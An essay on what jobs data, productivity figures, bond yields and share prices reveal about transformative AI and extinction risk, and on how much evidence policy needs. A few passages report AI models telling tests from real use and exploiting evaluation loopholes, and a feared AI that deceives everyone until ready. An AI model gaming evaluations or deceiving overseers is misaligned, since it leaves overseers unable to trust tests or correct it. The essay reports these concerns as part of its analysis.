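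Perhaps the strongest evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official employment records. The survey recorded who used chatbots, whereas exposure studies infer this from job titles. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation.

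This is good evidence that early chatbots had little effect on people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because the pay and hours of people in work are a poor guide to what happened to applicants whom nobody hired. The data also stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution more generally that firms choosing to adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect employment, which complicates comparisons between the two.

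SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found that hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI began to fall in the United States and Britain in 2022. That is a little early if AI is the cause, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. That seems right for total employment. The evidence that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has declined is fairly strong, and the evidence that AI caused the decline is suggestive.

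### Which jobs count as exposed

Most of these studies depend on a ranking of occupations by exposure, and researchers do not agree on how to make one. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five methods in July 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, recounts:

1. Records of what workers do with Claude.
2. The same for Microsoft Copilot.
3. Experts' judgements of which skills AI could in theory replace.
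4. ChatGPT's own ratings of how useful it would be for each task.
5. Mentions of AI skills in job advertisements.

The first two methods measure use, and they give lower figures than the other three, which measure potential, regardless of whether anyone has adopted AI for the work or would find it worth the cost. Slok found that the five methods disagree most about the jobs people think are most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. For example, AI could probably handle most of a tax preparer's routine returns, so a measure of potential ranks the job near the top, but a measure of use ranks it much lower if few tax preparers use Claude.

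This is a serious problem for judging whether a particular job is in danger. It matters less for the 19% gap, because sorting occupations into fifths requires only a rough ranking. If one measure scores translators at 90 and another at 50, both will put them in the top fifth as long as four-fifths of occupations score below 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five alternative measures, though not the same five as Slok's. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10–13% under every one.

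However, agreement between the measures does not prove that AI is responsible. Nearly all of them give high scores to office work that involves a lot of reading and writing, so anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 would show up in them too.

### More code, but how much more output?

If AI is making workers much more productive, their output should eventually increase. Programming is the natural place to look because AI is good at it and software development produces detailed records.

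*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer did double. The share of changes that the firm later had to undo did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality. But this is a single firm, and developers under orders to produce more can split the same work into smaller pull requests.

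Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have improved the products, but if so, users had not responded much, because downloads did not rise to match.

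The most likely explanation is that writing code was never the only constraint on releases. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and find customers. An official might conclude that AI had doubled programmers' output or had almost no effect on it, depending on whether they looked only at pull requests or only at downloads.

Firms outside the software industry report limited gains. Genre and Parpais (2026) describe an early 2026 Banque de France survey of French firms with at least 20 employees, in which 67% said they used generative AI. Of those users, 31% had already seen productivity gains, which is about a fifth of all the firms surveyed. The survey counts the firms that noticed a gain but does not measure how large the gain was.

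The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. This is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history because most of the money goes on imports, and GDP counts only domestic production. If a data centre costs $10 billion and $7 billion of that pays for foreign chips and equipment, building it adds $3 billion to GDP. Furman puts the total at about 0.6% when he includes the effect of the stock market boom.

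Both of Furman's figures reflect what people have spent in the hope of future profits, not what AI can do, and they would be just as large if the data centres turned out to be useless. Evidence that AI is making the economy more productive would have to come from output per hour of work, and he calls the signs there "debatable and not large".

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement on what to do while the data remain unclear. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names its organisers as Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR. The statement makes three claims:

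1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include job displacement on a large scale, and the benefits could include much higher living standards.
3. People in economics, government and the technology industry should start preparing immediately, by studying what such AI would do to the economy and by setting up institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

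The first two claims only describe what "may" or "could" happen, so people with very different expectations can sign. Daron Acemoglu signed, although he has long doubted that AI will soon bring large productivity gains. Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made him more worried about disruption in the near term. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time. Some signatories therefore work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is powerful, but that incentive is a weaker explanation for Acemoglu's signature.

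The statement is awkward for officials who want to wait, because it shows that many of the people best placed to read the economic evidence think governments should prepare before that evidence is clear. Korinek commented that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". But the three claims name job displacement and do not mention extinction, so an economist could sign the statement and still believe that warnings of extinction are nonsense or should come second. The statement supports early action on the economy, but the case for early action on existential risk needs further reasons.

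### Three views of AI and work

Economists can accept the same figures and still expect very different futures. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts opinion into three loose groups.

The *alarmed*, including Amodei with his forecast about entry-level jobs, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. Their view holds only if AI can soon do most office tasks, employers adopt it quickly, and new jobs do not appear fast enough to replace those lost. To illustrate the last condition, suppose a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one attendant. Productivity rises, but there are three fewer jobs unless the savings create work elsewhere.

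The *patient* expect the same process to take several decades. They think AI still lacks abilities that long, complicated work requires, that it is too unreliable, and that firms take years to reorganise around any new technology. Even a low error rate is a serious obstacle in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Since nobody knows beforehand which jobs contain mistakes, somebody has to check all of them.

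The *excited* expect AI to create more work than it destroys. They think workers will focus on what AI does badly, customers will spend the money they save on other things, and new kinds of business will appear. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. The result is encouraging for the firms that automated, but it doesn't show what happened to workers at their competitors.

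Tests of AI on realistic work support both those who are alarmed and those who would wait. In March 2026, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's on 83% of a set of tasks that take people about seven hours on average. In the same month, the best system on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that can take several days, matched the human standard on about 4% of them. Both results predate the models of autumn 2026. The gap suggests that the length and messiness of a job greatly affect how well AI does it, and many jobs in the economy are long and messy.

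Tawil thinks the three views could also prove right in turn. For example, slow adoption could make the patient group look right until a research breakthrough removed the obstacles. He recommends measures that most people in all three groups could accept: better data on how firms use AI, and trials of retraining and of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs.

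### Telling ordinary automation from transformative AI

The official can use these disagreements to decide which figures are worth waiting for. He might use "ordinary automation" to mean AI that takes over some tasks while people move to others, as happened when telephone switchboards were automated. To distinguish this from the start of transformative AI, he needs findings that are much more likely in one case than the other.

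| Finding | Under ordinary automation | If AI is becoming transformative | Use for telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer young people get jobs in exposed occupations | Likely | Likely in the early years | Little |
| Workers produce much more code or other intermediate work | Likely | Likely | Little |
| Data-centre construction raises GDP | Likely while investors are hopeful | Likely | Little |
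| Finished products multiply as fast as the code behind them | Possible in a few industries | Likely in many industries | Moderate |
| Experienced workers lose jobs in many occupations, and other jobs do not grow to absorb them | Unlikely except in a recession | Likely if AI can do most work | High, if it lasts through a recovery |
| GDP grows at several times its usual rate for years | Very unlikely | Likely | Very high, but late |

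Nearly everything that economists had measured by late 2026 belongs in the first three rows. For example, if the official thinks a gap like the 19% one has a probability of 0.7 when AI is on the way to being transformative and 0.5 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, which raises a 20% belief in transformative AI to only about 26%. The absence of mass unemployment is similarly weak evidence against transformative AI, because many people who are alarmed about AI, like those who prefer to wait, would not have expected mass unemployment this early.

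The evidence in the last row would be nearly decisive, but it would appear only after a transformation had happened. Tawil lists some indicators that should change sooner, such as how reliably AI completes long tasks and how much the quickest adopters spend on it. These are less direct evidence, because a system can be reliable in a test and still take years to change an industry.

A compromise is to watch where young workers go. In the ADP sample, growth in jobs less exposed to AI has offset about two-thirds of the employment that 22–25-year-olds lost in exposed jobs. Ordinary automation usually produces this kind of offset, though some of the growth might have happened without AI. Ordinary automation would become a much less convincing explanation if the offset fell towards zero while the economy was growing and the losses began to reach workers in their thirties and forties.

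## What asset prices say about AI risk

Growth at several times its usual rate would settle the matter, but the official might wait many years to see it. He could get an earlier warning from asset prices, because they reflect what people expect. Anyone who buys a 30-year bond in 2026 has to form expectations about the 2040s and 2050s, and the price moves as soon as enough buyers change their minds. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), the economist says that the payments behind the stock market's value lie 10 or 20 years ahead on average. If investors came to expect an upheaval in 2035, prices could move in 2027, while the jobs reports still looked ordinary.

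Prices can respond to an argument that contains no new data. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI has replaced so many white-collar workers that consumer spending is collapsing. Share prices fell soon afterwards, and Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* names the essay as one catalyst. Halperin doubted its economics, since any income that workers lose must go to somebody else who can spend it. Investors may therefore react to poor arguments about AI as well as good ones.

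### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that people who fear extinction from AI should have to address the evidence from asset prices. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, an October 2024 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he describes a debate in Berkeley where several of them insisted that extinction would come as a complete surprise, because a very capable AI would deceive everyone until it was ready.

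Cowen replies that if evidence of danger mounts over the next 20 years, some investors should find it convincing and sell, so prices should fall at least partway before the catastrophe. Predicting that prices will not fall in advance therefore means predicting that 20 years of events and arguments will persuade nobody new. He asks why anyone should hold the view now if that much further evidence will not make it more convincing.

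This is a good reply to someone who says both that the evidence is growing and that investors will never notice it. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, because on his view there may be little to notice before a sudden jump. A theory can be right without persuading people, but anyone who holds this one has to accept that nothing will confirm it until it is too late. Cowen also assumes that an investor who becomes convinced of the danger will sell, which is less obvious than it sounds.

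In August 2026, Cowen turned the argument into financial advice in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. The usual way to bet on a fall is to *short* an asset, which means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. The loss has no upper limit if the price keeps rising. Cowen instead recommends *put options*, which give their owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that are well "out of the money", meaning the fixed price is far below the current one, and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary investments.

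Suppose a share in an index fund costs $100, and a put, the right to sell the share for $70 at any time in the next year, costs $1. An investor worried about AI buys 5,000 puts for $5,000. If the fund never falls below $70, she loses the $5,000. If it crashes to $40, each put is worth $30 and she collects $150,000. Cowen thinks many of the bad AI scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of visible trouble in which she could collect the money well before anybody died. If the trouble never comes, she can regard the premiums as insurance she didn't need. He suspects that people who worry about AI don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect things to go so badly.

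Whether the puts are worth buying depends on their price, which Cowen does not discuss. At these invented prices, a buyer breaks even on average if a crash of that size has a one-in-30 chance each year. Someone who sees a 10% chance of such a crash in the next 20 years puts the yearly chance at only about 0.5%, so she would get back about 16 cents on average for each dollar of premium. Buying makes sense for her only if a dollar during the crash would be worth more than six times as much to her as a dollar now. Someone who expects visible trouble within a few years, at 5% a year, would get back $1.50 on average for each dollar, so it is harder for her to explain why she hasn't bought any. Not buying puts is therefore some evidence that a person doesn't sincerely expect trouble soon, but very little evidence that she doesn't sincerely see a 10% risk over the coming decades.

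### A boom before any disaster

The science journalist Tom Chivers, whose reply Cowen quotes in the same post, says the challenge misses the point. His median expectation is that AI "boosts the economy enormously", so betting that prices will fall would be a terrible idea. He also sees a real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case the winnings would be useless.

The political commentator Matthew Yglesias makes a similar reply in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). The people he knows who worry about AI safety mostly gave him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and he says the advice he took has paid off well. Some of them recommend out-of-the-money *call* options, which pay off when the market rises sharply. He argues that this advice is consistent with their worry, because they believe both that AI will become transformative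 and that this carries a real chance of extinction. The first belief matters most to an investor. In market terms, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is "all a bubble".

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an investor gives extinction a 10% chance and otherwise expects company profits, and so share prices, to double. She would value shares worth $100 without an AI boom at 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $0 = $180, and would outbid a sceptic who expects no boom. Cowen's 2024 argument is then much weaker, because people who come to believe in the danger could push share prices up.

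Cowen's 2026 advice withstands the objections better. Chivers's objection to shorting does not apply to someone who keeps her shares and adds a few puts. The puts can still protect her after a boom if she buys new ones each year. If the fund rises from $100 to $300 and then halves, a put that she bought at the start with a fixed price of $70 pays nothing, but one she bought at the peak with a fixed price of $210 pays $60. Cowen also has an answer to the objection that the winnings would be useless, provided there is some time between the first alarm and the end. In 2024 he suggested that worriers could send their profits to Somalia and relieve suffering there for a few years.

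Cowen assumes a period of warning before disaster, which Chivers leaves out. Which of them is right depends on whether AI disrupts the economy before it becomes dangerous. Models that were unreleased or little used have shown dangerous skills in tests, which is a reason not to count on a long warning. Even with a warning, share prices might keep rising if AI companies were earning huge profits while people lost control of AI.

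A crash in AI shares would not show that people worried about AI risk are right. In July 2026 tech shares fell steeply, and Cowen notes that one AI-oriented hedge fund, Situational Awareness, lost $35 billion in two weeks. Krugman warned against reading much into such events in *The Chips Are Down*, a talk he recorded while shares were falling. Put options might have made money in those weeks, but the most likely bad news behind a fall in AI shares is that AI will earn less than investors had hoped. According to Yglesias, that is evidence against the safety view.

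### Why interest rates might be a better gauge

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prospect of fast growth and the risk of extinction should both raise long-term real interest rates, so their effects would not cancel out. Both give people less reason to save. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years would rather spend now, when an extra dollar matters more to her, and someone who expects to be dead by then would also rather spend now. When fewer people are willing to lend, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

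The relationship is a version of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait.
- δ (delta) is the yearly probability of extinction.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

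Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ, but a separate δ makes its effect easier to see.

With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2% and no risk of extinction, a saver who lends money for a year needs 1% to make up for the wait. She will also be 2% richer by then, and with γ = 1 each dollar will be worth 2% less to her, so she needs another 2%. The real interest rate is therefore 1% + 2% = 3%. If there is also a 3% chance each year that everyone dies, she needs a further 3% to make up for the chance that she will never spend the money, and the rate rises to 6%.

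Faster growth also raises the rate. In an example from Chow and colleagues, 30% growth with no extinction risk gives a rate of 31%, whereas real rates in their data had never passed 5%. But the rate alone can't distinguish growth from extinction risk. Growth of 5% a year with no extinction risk gives a rate of 6%, as does 2% growth with a 3% yearly risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the two extremes "doom" and "bliss", and prove that in a standard model they affect bond prices identically, because money is useless to people who are dead or can already have everything they want.

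Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would lower them, while safe, rapid growth could move them either way. Growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate r that investors use to discount those profits. A share that pays a $1 dividend growing at rate g is worth about $1 ÷ (r − g). Suppose r = ρ + γg, where ρ is how much people discount the future and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and g = 2%, r is 5% and the share is worth about $33. If growth rises to 5%, r rises to 11% and the share is worth about $17. With a lower γ, faster growth can raise the price instead.

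### The evidence for the link

Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly, using inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. They plotted the yields against economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with data starting in 1985 at the earliest. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. A rougher check used interest rates and growth not adjusted for inflation, with data from 39 countries since 1954. Higher rates there also went with faster growth over the next decade.

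They acknowledged the weaknesses. The periods overlap, the four economies move together, and interest rates and growth both change slowly, so hundreds of data points may amount to only a few independent observations. Both rates and growth were also higher a few decades ago than in the 2010s, and two series that fall together will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

No comparable data exist for extinction, so the evidence comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi and people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. In another experiment in Malawi, people who learned they would probably live longer than they had thought invested more in farming and livestock. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.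 These findings fit the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. However, these people learned about a personal danger from a doctor or researcher, whereas savers would have to be convinced by a contested argument about a danger nobody has experienced.

The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), improved the evidence on growth. It added professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries, adjusted interest rates for the risk of government default, and tested whether changes in expected growth came with changes in rates. It also used surprise news about valuable patents, which raises expected growth for reasons largely unrelated to monetary policy. Rates rose with expected growth in these tests too.

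The original post claimed that every mainstream model supported the argument, but the later paper lists cases where the part about growth fails. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In the standard formula, the reduction is half of γ² times the variance of growth. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is ½ × 4 × 0.01, or 2 percentage points, which would fully offset the rise in rates from a 2% yearly risk of extinction.

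Fear of a disaster that people expect to survive, such as a depression or a war, also pushes interest rates down, because it gives them good reason to buy safe bonds. Much of what people fear from AI is survivable in this way. If investors took every AI danger seriously, this demand for bonds might offset any upward pressure from other AI risks and leave interest rates roughly where they were.

### Real yields in late 2026

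Before the original post appeared, the 30-year US real rate had risen from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong, in which case at least $1 trillion could be made in the US government bond market alone.

Real yields are much higher now than at the end of 2022, when the 10-year inflation-linked US bond yielded 1.6%. It yielded 2.95% on 3 December 2026, according to Lange (2026) in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. In August the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, puts the 30-year yield at about 2.95% in late September.

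So both rates have risen by roughly 1.35 percentage points since the post. If the whole rise came from δ, it would imply that investors had added about 13% to the chance of extinction within ten years, and about 33% to the chance within 30. Hardly anyone reads the rise this way, because there are several more ordinary explanations:

- **War and tariffs.** Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after the US tariffs of "Liberation Day" and again after the start of the war between the United States and Iran.
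- **Government borrowing.** A fund manager told Fortune that investors have to absorb a growing supply of government debt while deficits are large and the Federal Reserve is no longer a major buyer.
- **Borrowing for data centres.** Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, connects the rise with heavier bond sales by AI companies and governments, and reports that real yields in several large economies have climbed to levels not seen for over ten years.
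- **Unpredictable policy.** Baker (2026), in *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High*, adds a premium for a US government that ignores its own trade agreements. Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) similarly finds that investors want a bigger reward for lending over long periods.

In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) found that most of the rise in the 10-year yield between late February and late September 2026 was in the real rate, with little of it explained by expected inflation.

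The timing fits the explanations based on war and debt. The ordinary 30-year yield rose by a full percentage point between 27 February and 5 October, then fell by more than a third of a point by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Anthropic released its record-breaking Claude Fable 5.2 while the yield was falling, so growing awareness of AI's power is not an obvious explanation for the movements.

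Borrowing for data centres makes interest rates harder to interpret, because it could raise them without anybody fearing extinction or saving less. The effect may be limited. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) observes that many AI companies' bonds have begun to pay noticeably more than government bonds, which suggests that investors see the two as different products that compete less for the same money. But the spending itself shows that companies expect a great deal from AI. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were on course to roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

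In March, when the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, Halperin called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations for AI common in San Francisco. That still seems right now that the rate is 2.95%. He concedes that growth of 5% a year, which would astound most economists, would be hard to detect in interest rates. He uses rates only to rule out something like 30% growth within a few years, and the figures support that conclusion.

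### Money that nobody will live to spend

The interest-rate argument assumes that informed investors would act on what they know, but they may have little reason to. Suppose a fund manager in 2026 is sure that AI will make money useless by 2036, through extinction or abundance. She could bet on rising rates by shorting long-term bonds. Her profit could be large, because a bond that pays $100 in today's money after 30 years is worth about $41 at a real rate of 3% and $17 at 6%. But rates will rise only if a great many savers come to agree with her. If they agree in 2031, she has at most five years to spend the profit, and if they never do, her capital stays tied up in the bet until money is useless.

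An investor who bets on interest rates rising because she expects AI to end the world would be betting on when other people change their minds. If she is sure of her forecast, she will save less and spend more, but no single person can spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. That would take millions of ordinary savers. On this view, interest rates reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed investors, and a low rate is mainly evidence that most savers have not thought about the end of the world or do not believe in it.

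This objection is strong against the idea that a few experts will correct the price, but it is incomplete. The manager could profit before everyone agrees with her, because a moderate change in opinion would move yields somewhat, and the Citrini episode suggests that opinion about AI can shift within weeks. Some people could also benefit without waiting for opinion to change. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon should borrow at low rates and spend the money now, for example on AI safety. If the world ended in year ten of a 30-year loan, they would not have to make the remaining payments. But lenders want collateral, which limits how far even a confident borrower can push up rates.

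### Growth is not one thing

In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Nicholas Decker raises a different objection, that growth can mean better goods as well as more of the same ones, as with televisions, which have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly brings better goods, an extra dollar may be worth more in the future than it is now. Someone who expects a treatment in 2045 that adds 20 healthy years to her life has an excellent reason to save for it, even if she will be much richer by then. Expectations of transformative AI could then lower interest rates.

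Chow and colleagues do not go as far as Decker, but they accept that new goods could stop a coming boom from raising interest rates. Their argument about extinction still holds, because a new treatment has no value to people who will not be alive to buy it. Given Decker's point, low rates are poor evidence against a coming boom but somewhat better evidence against widespread fear of extinction.

Inequality also makes interest rates harder to interpret. If the gains from AI go mostly to people who own shares, everyone else may save more because they fear for their wages, and they may prefer safe bonds. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model of this situation, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Chow and colleagues had expected inequality to matter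 less, because rich investors have the most influence on prices and would want to spend their coming wealth early. Using a different model, Maresca (2025) had found that expectations of transformative AI could push interest rates up, as households competed to own wealth before it arrived. Since plausible assumptions can lead to either result, officials should be wary of any confident reading of a bond yield.

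Long-term US bond yields have fallen around major AI model releases, although on the Ramsey rule good news about AI progress should have raised them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (latest version July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

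In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release either made investors expect consumption to grow by 0.049 percentage points a year less or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Taken literally, 30 such releases would have lowered that estimate by almost three percentage points in about three years, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that investors expect AI growth to improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They also cite Björkegren's finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, a difference that none of these explanations obviously predicts.

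The safest conclusion from the study is that many bond investors pay attention to AI. That weakens the claim that they have never considered it, but the study does not show what they have concluded.

### How much danger a bond yield could hide

The Ramsey rule also gives a rough idea of how large a risk would have to be before the official could see it. The table shows how much the chance that money becomes useless within a given time, by extinction or by abundance, should add to the real interest rate if every investor believed it and nothing else changed. The chance is spread evenly over the years.

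| Chance that money becomes useless | Added to the rate if within 10 years | Added to the rate if within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.7 points | 2.3 points |

A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would raise bond yields by more than twice the real yield of December 2026. Investors as a group plainly do not believe the risk is that high, and the official can fairly put this to anyone who does. A 10% chance within 30 years would raise yields by 0.35 points, about a third of the rise in the 30-year yield between February and October 2026. The official could not separate that from the effects of a war, a budget deficit and a wave of corporate borrowing, so an ordinary bond yield provides almost no evidence for or against a risk of this size (its likelihood ratio is close to one).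 Yet 10% is roughly the level at which many people who worry about extinction would already want governments to act.

Even when the yield carries information, it reflects only the opinions of investors, most of whom have no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a very capable AI. The official should give it about as much weight as a large survey of well-informed people with money at stake, and less if he thinks they have mostly been thinking about AI's profits.

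If real yields suddenly jumped to 8% with no war or fiscal crisis to explain it, he would have good reason to think that investors expected something enormous. He could compare bonds with shares to judge whether they expected faster growth in a world that goes on much as before. But Andrews and Farboodi show that he could not tell from any comparison of prices whether the rest of the jump came from hope of limitless wealth or fear of extinction.

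## How much evidence policy needs before acting

The official can learn very little about a 10% risk spread over 30 years from jobs reports, productivity figures and bond yields, but he still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench measures that don't work, but strong evidence may come too late to protect people from serious harm.

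Safety tests do not remove the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof of danger, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who wants stronger evidence before passing a law has to explain why a law needs more evidence than a company's safeguard. One answer is that a bad law is harder to reverse and may last for decades.

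### The veto of SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced the dilemma in 2024, when the state legislature sent him a bill called SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to have a way to turn off models under their control, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

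In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.

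Newsom did not explain what a trajectory analysis would contain. The phrase suggests evidence about where AI's abilities are heading, which could exist before anyone was harmed, but he did not say what finding would have satisfied him. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. His examples of current risks included workforce disruption, so in practice he was more willing to sign laws on harms of that kind than on catastrophe.

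Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a statement from California Senate District 11 that the message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said that nobody could enforce AI companies' voluntary promises.

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers made a more careful case for a high standard in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because a major law may otherwise do more harm than good. One example is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The United States and the European Union had both chosen such thresholds, but the researchers saw no solid evidence for the numbers.

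They want studies to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing one step towards a weapon with a search engine and a 3% chance with an AI system. The marginal risk at that step is two percentage points. Testing only whether the AI can explain the step would not measure this difference, because the search engine might explain it too.

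Transformer observed in 2024 that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could be catastrophic, and often implied that policy should ignore such risks until more was known. That complaint is fair to some of them, but less fair to Bommasani and colleagues, who expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future. They wanted early-warning systems as soon as possible, with laboratory tests and monitoring after release, and favoured making developers disclose more. They set a high standard of evidence for laws that commit a government heavily, though they did not say which laws those are.

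### Resilience and its limits

Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, developed the argument further with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject the usual way of weighing a catastrophe, multiplying its probability by the harm it would cause. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude.

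Catastrophic misalignment has been called a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It has been compared to the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison supports doing research, but it supports waiting for the results only if they will arrive in time. Astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and could expect better measurements well before it, whereas nobody knows when AI might become dangerous.

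Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a demanding principle, since reasonable people also disagree about whether a rival country will attack, yet governments tax their citizens to prepare for it. The argument has more force against a ban on publishing a model than against a requirement to report an accident.

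They propose building *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of preventing a technology's spread. Many of the measures they suggest are what they call "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, funding research on risks, and making companies report accidents.

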